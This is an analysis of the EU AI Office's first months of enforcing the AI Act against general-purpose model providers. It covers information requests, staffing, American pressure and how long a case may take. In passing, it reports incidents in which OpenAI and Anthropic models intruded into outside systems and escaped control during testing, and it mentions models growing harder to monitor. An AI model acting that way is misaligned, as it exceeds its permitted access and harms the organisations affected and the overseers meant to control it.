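Until August, the AI Office relied on technical compliance dialogues, in which providers supplied information and officials pressed them to improve how they assess and reduce risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found this supervision very cooperative. The European Commission said the Office would continue the talks after 2 August and "if anything, intensify" them. On 31 July, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed intrusions by their models, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security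 risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, disclosed them two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission confirmed them at its midday press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

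One group of questions, sent to some developers of the most advanced models, concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also asked how they respond to safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. All these topics appear in the Code of Practice, so a company that had signed it should have had most of the answers on file.

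The other group of questions concerned copyright and training data. These went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv reports that "more than 30" companies received these questions, but later reports give that figure as the total for both groups. It is therefore unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions.

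The copyright requests may have contributed to the rise in published training summaries since early August, but companies had begun rushing to publish them before the Office wrote to anyone.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may leave a simple request from the Office about an AI system unanswered. According to Euractiv, the Commission can then send a second request, and only after that does the company risk a fine for not replying. Article 101 of the AI Act does not distinguish between a first and a second request, so the second request looks more like a courtesy than a legal requirement.

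### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two companies whose agents had caused the most alarm may have received formal questions later than others. In August, Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the requests to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. Agence Europe, which Cornelißen cites, reported that the requests went mainly to companies outside that dialogue.

On 11 September, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. But he also said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commission would not say whether either company had received a formal request.

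The AI Office became more open in October. On the 9th, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on models that escape human control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin reports. The same day, she called the existing rules adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

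In an interview with a network of European news agencies, Virkkunen finally named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of binding requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), which reported on the interview on 12 October, adds that several Chinese companies had also received them. Virkkunen suspected that some of the AI companies' warnings about human extinction might be marketing, but said a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

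In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and mentioned the requests again. Euronews reported that day that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of the report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged these insufficient.

In November, the Commission asked further questions about how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since the incidents, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk notes. In December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

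Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. This matters legally because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. According to the same sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A case on that basis would be a difficult one to start with because it would have to settle whether the Act applies to models before release. A case about the websites missing from a training summary would be much easier to win, since anyone can see the omission, but it would do little to prevent another escape.

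### Staff and money

Critics have reasons to doubt that the AI Office can enforce the Act credibly. It has few staff, it belongs to a Commission with other interests, the United States threatens to retaliate, and the Office prefers dialogue to penalties. If these problems are serious enough, a company could reasonably expect to break the rules without being penalized.

The Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. Other counts differ slightly. Stan gives 36 for the evaluation unit, while Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s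 AI Office*).

The two teams most closely involved in enforcement had about 72 people. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, which would increase its staff by about a quarter, but the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission charge the largest platforms an annual fee for supervising them. The AI Act has no such fee, so the Office has to compete with other EU programmes for money.

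Whether 72 people are enough depends on how many companies they try to supervise. If they were divided equally among 30 providers, each provider would have between two and three officials. If they supervised only the 5 to 15 providers expected in the upper tier, each would have between 5 and 14.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, reasons in roughly this way. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, so the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested starting with areas such as cyber risks, but not neglecting biological weapons and loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot". She also expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. That period ends in early February 2027, so proceedings in December or January would still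 fall within it.

Concentrating on a few companies makes sense for the gravest risks, which mostly come from the most capable models. But other providers may notice that nobody is checking on them, or a smaller developer may release a model that is unusually good at one harmful task. The August requests look like a reasonable compromise, because the Office could send many companies much the same copyright questions with little effort and keep its specialists for the few that also had to explain their safety practices.

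The AI Office also has outside help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Cornelißen, ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model earlier in the year, so these tests appear to rest on the companies' cooperation rather than on the Commission's power to demand an evaluation. If so, the companies could normally withdraw access.

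The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) reports that the 60 members of the Scientific Panel were appointed on 1 June. Their knowledge covers most of the risks in the Code, but most members work at universities, so they cannot replace full-time officials. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

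The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing of models. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total for outside specialists to help it assess the risks of advanced models. The Commission can buy testing capacity faster than it can recruit permanent staff, but officials still have to judge the results and defend them in court.

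Some practical questions about outside evaluators remain open. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the Office held on these evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Office has since used the Commission's *Call for participants* to ask experts for input on embedded evaluations, in which evaluators typically work inside the company with access similar to that of its staff.

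Experts considered resources important well before the Office had any enforcement powers. In mid-2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers questions in successive rounds, for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). Of the 203 people they invited from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, 22 responded in the first round and 19 in the second, 29 different people in all.

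In the second round, 18 respondents rated six factors that might help EU regulation of AI stay effective as the technology changes. Sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities came first. Fifteen respondents rated them important, and 12 of those chose the highest rating. Being able to update the law through delegated and implementing acts came second, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under official supervision, came last.

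The 84% is less impressive than it sounds because there were fewer than 20 respondents. Only one person from industry took part in the second round, while five worked for the Commission or Parliament, and officials tend to support funding for their own institutions. Respondents were also asked what matters, so their answers don't show how many staff would be enough. In the first round, Ojanen and colleagues found no strong consensus on whether the AI Office would become a powerful enforcement agency, though respondents generally wanted it to.

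The Office is too small to watch every provider closely, but it could bring a case against one or two. Companies will look for such a case when deciding how seriously to take the Act.

### Independence and American pressure

The AI Office is not independent of the Commission. Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, both promotes European technology and speaks for the enforcement of rules that fall mainly on its American competitors. This could distort decisions in two directions, since an American company can claim that a fine is industrial policy and a European company such as Mistral AI can hope for leniency.

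But the Commission has no independent regulator enforcing competition law for it either, and it has still fined Google billions of euros. Political influence can delay its decisions. In September 2025, the Commission was about to fine Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business when, according to press reports at the time, its trade commissioner objected. The Commission postponed the decision for a few days and then imposed the fine.

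Independence also doesn't guarantee vigorous enforcement. Ireland's data protection authority is independent of its government but still became a bottleneck. A separate agency would be harder for a trade commissioner to interfere with, but it would still need staff, money and the courage to use its powers.

EU fines on American technology companies have been followed by threats and an entry ban from Washington. In July 2026, the Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined the social network X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner and leading advocate of the Digital Services Act, from entering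 the country.

In both cases, the Commission announced the fine despite knowing that the US government would object, which is evidence that enforcement is possible despite American pressure. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because outsiders may never find out if the Commission drops a case or accepts a mild settlement to avoid a trade dispute.

The pressure may now ease a little. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU hopes Trump's weaker position after the midterm elections will make a global agreement on AI more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss the subject with Congress. But the threats have come from Trump rather than Congress, and he remains in office.

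American pressure probably matters most for the strongest measures. A company can pay a fine and keep selling its model, but a recall would take the model away from European businesses that have built products on it, so the Commission would face complaints from Europe as well as the US. An order to improve safeguards would be far less disruptive and much easier to defend as a safety measure.

### The preference for dialogue

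A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers while following the market and the concerns of national regulators and citizens. In a new field, dialogue lets officials explain what they expect before a company makes an expensive mistake, and a company may fix within weeks a problem that it would otherwise dispute in court for years.

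This approach had critics even before enforcement began. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in July that Europe had answered the Hugging Face intrusion with "silence". Researchers and civil society organisations wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases.

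Uuk describes a second open letter, from the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain to the heads of government in the European Council. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with any further steps that prove necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about matters such as training compute and test results. This second demand is more useful because penalties need reliable evidence.

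Events since August support part of this criticism. Informal questions about copyright had gone unanswered, and the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient. Companies in close dialogue with the Office were less likely to get a formal request in August. If Bloomberg is right that OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests only in October, those requests came more than two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The Commission cannot order a model provider to preserve evidence, so the logs it needs could be lost during a delay of that length.

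The Commission can reply that it escalated when dialogue failed. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents, then sent formal requests, then asked further questions, and it is now reportedly preparing proceedings. Regnier said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer "just a set of rules on paper". That was an exaggeration, since nobody had yet faced proceedings over a model under the Act, but the Commission's steps suggest that it is willing to go beyond dialogue.

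The critics' four reasons therefore suggest that the Office will probably bring few cases, choose them partly on political grounds, and be slow to take each formal step, but not that it cannot enforce the Act. Companies with a large European business still risk a fine, though they do not yet know how long the Commission will need to impose one.

### How long a case may take

The best available guide is the Commission's first case against X under the Digital Services Act. That law was also new, the company was also American, and the same Commission department was in charge. In December 2025, in its first decision in the case, the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a defective advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data.

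| Step | X | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Commission can enforce the rules | August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First reported formal request for information | 12 October 2023 | October 2026 |
| Formal proceedings | 18 December 2023 | Possibly December 2026 or January 2027 |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | None yet |
| Decision | 5 December 2025 | None yet |

So far, the AI Office has kept a similar pace. But the later stages of the case against X took longer. The Commission needed almost seven months to reach preliminary findings and almost 17 more to reach a decision. At that speed, a case against OpenAI that opened in mid-January 2027 would produce preliminary findings in August 2027 and a decision around the end of 2028. By then, the company would probably have replaced the model several times. A fine could still deter other companies, but an order to change that model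 would come too late to be of much use.

An AI case could easily take longer. Anyone with an account could see X's verification badges, whereas the evidence about a failed test is on the developer's own servers. The Commission had also formally designated X as a very large platform, which settled that the Digital Services Act applied to it, but OpenAI and Anthropic can dispute whether the AI Act covered their models. The decision against X dealt only with the more straightforward issues, and the Commission was still examining how the platform handles illegal content and disinformation.

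On the other hand, X fought the case, and a provider that wants to keep good relations with the Commission may prefer to settle. In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards in the EU within days and promised not to bring them back, and the Commission made the promise binding 105 days after opening the case.

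OpenAI or Anthropic could make a similar offer, such as running hacking tests only on computers with no internet connection. The Commission could then secure an improvement within months and avoid a long argument about its jurisdiction. But no court would rule on whether the Act covers models in testing, so the next company whose model escaped could raise the same objection.
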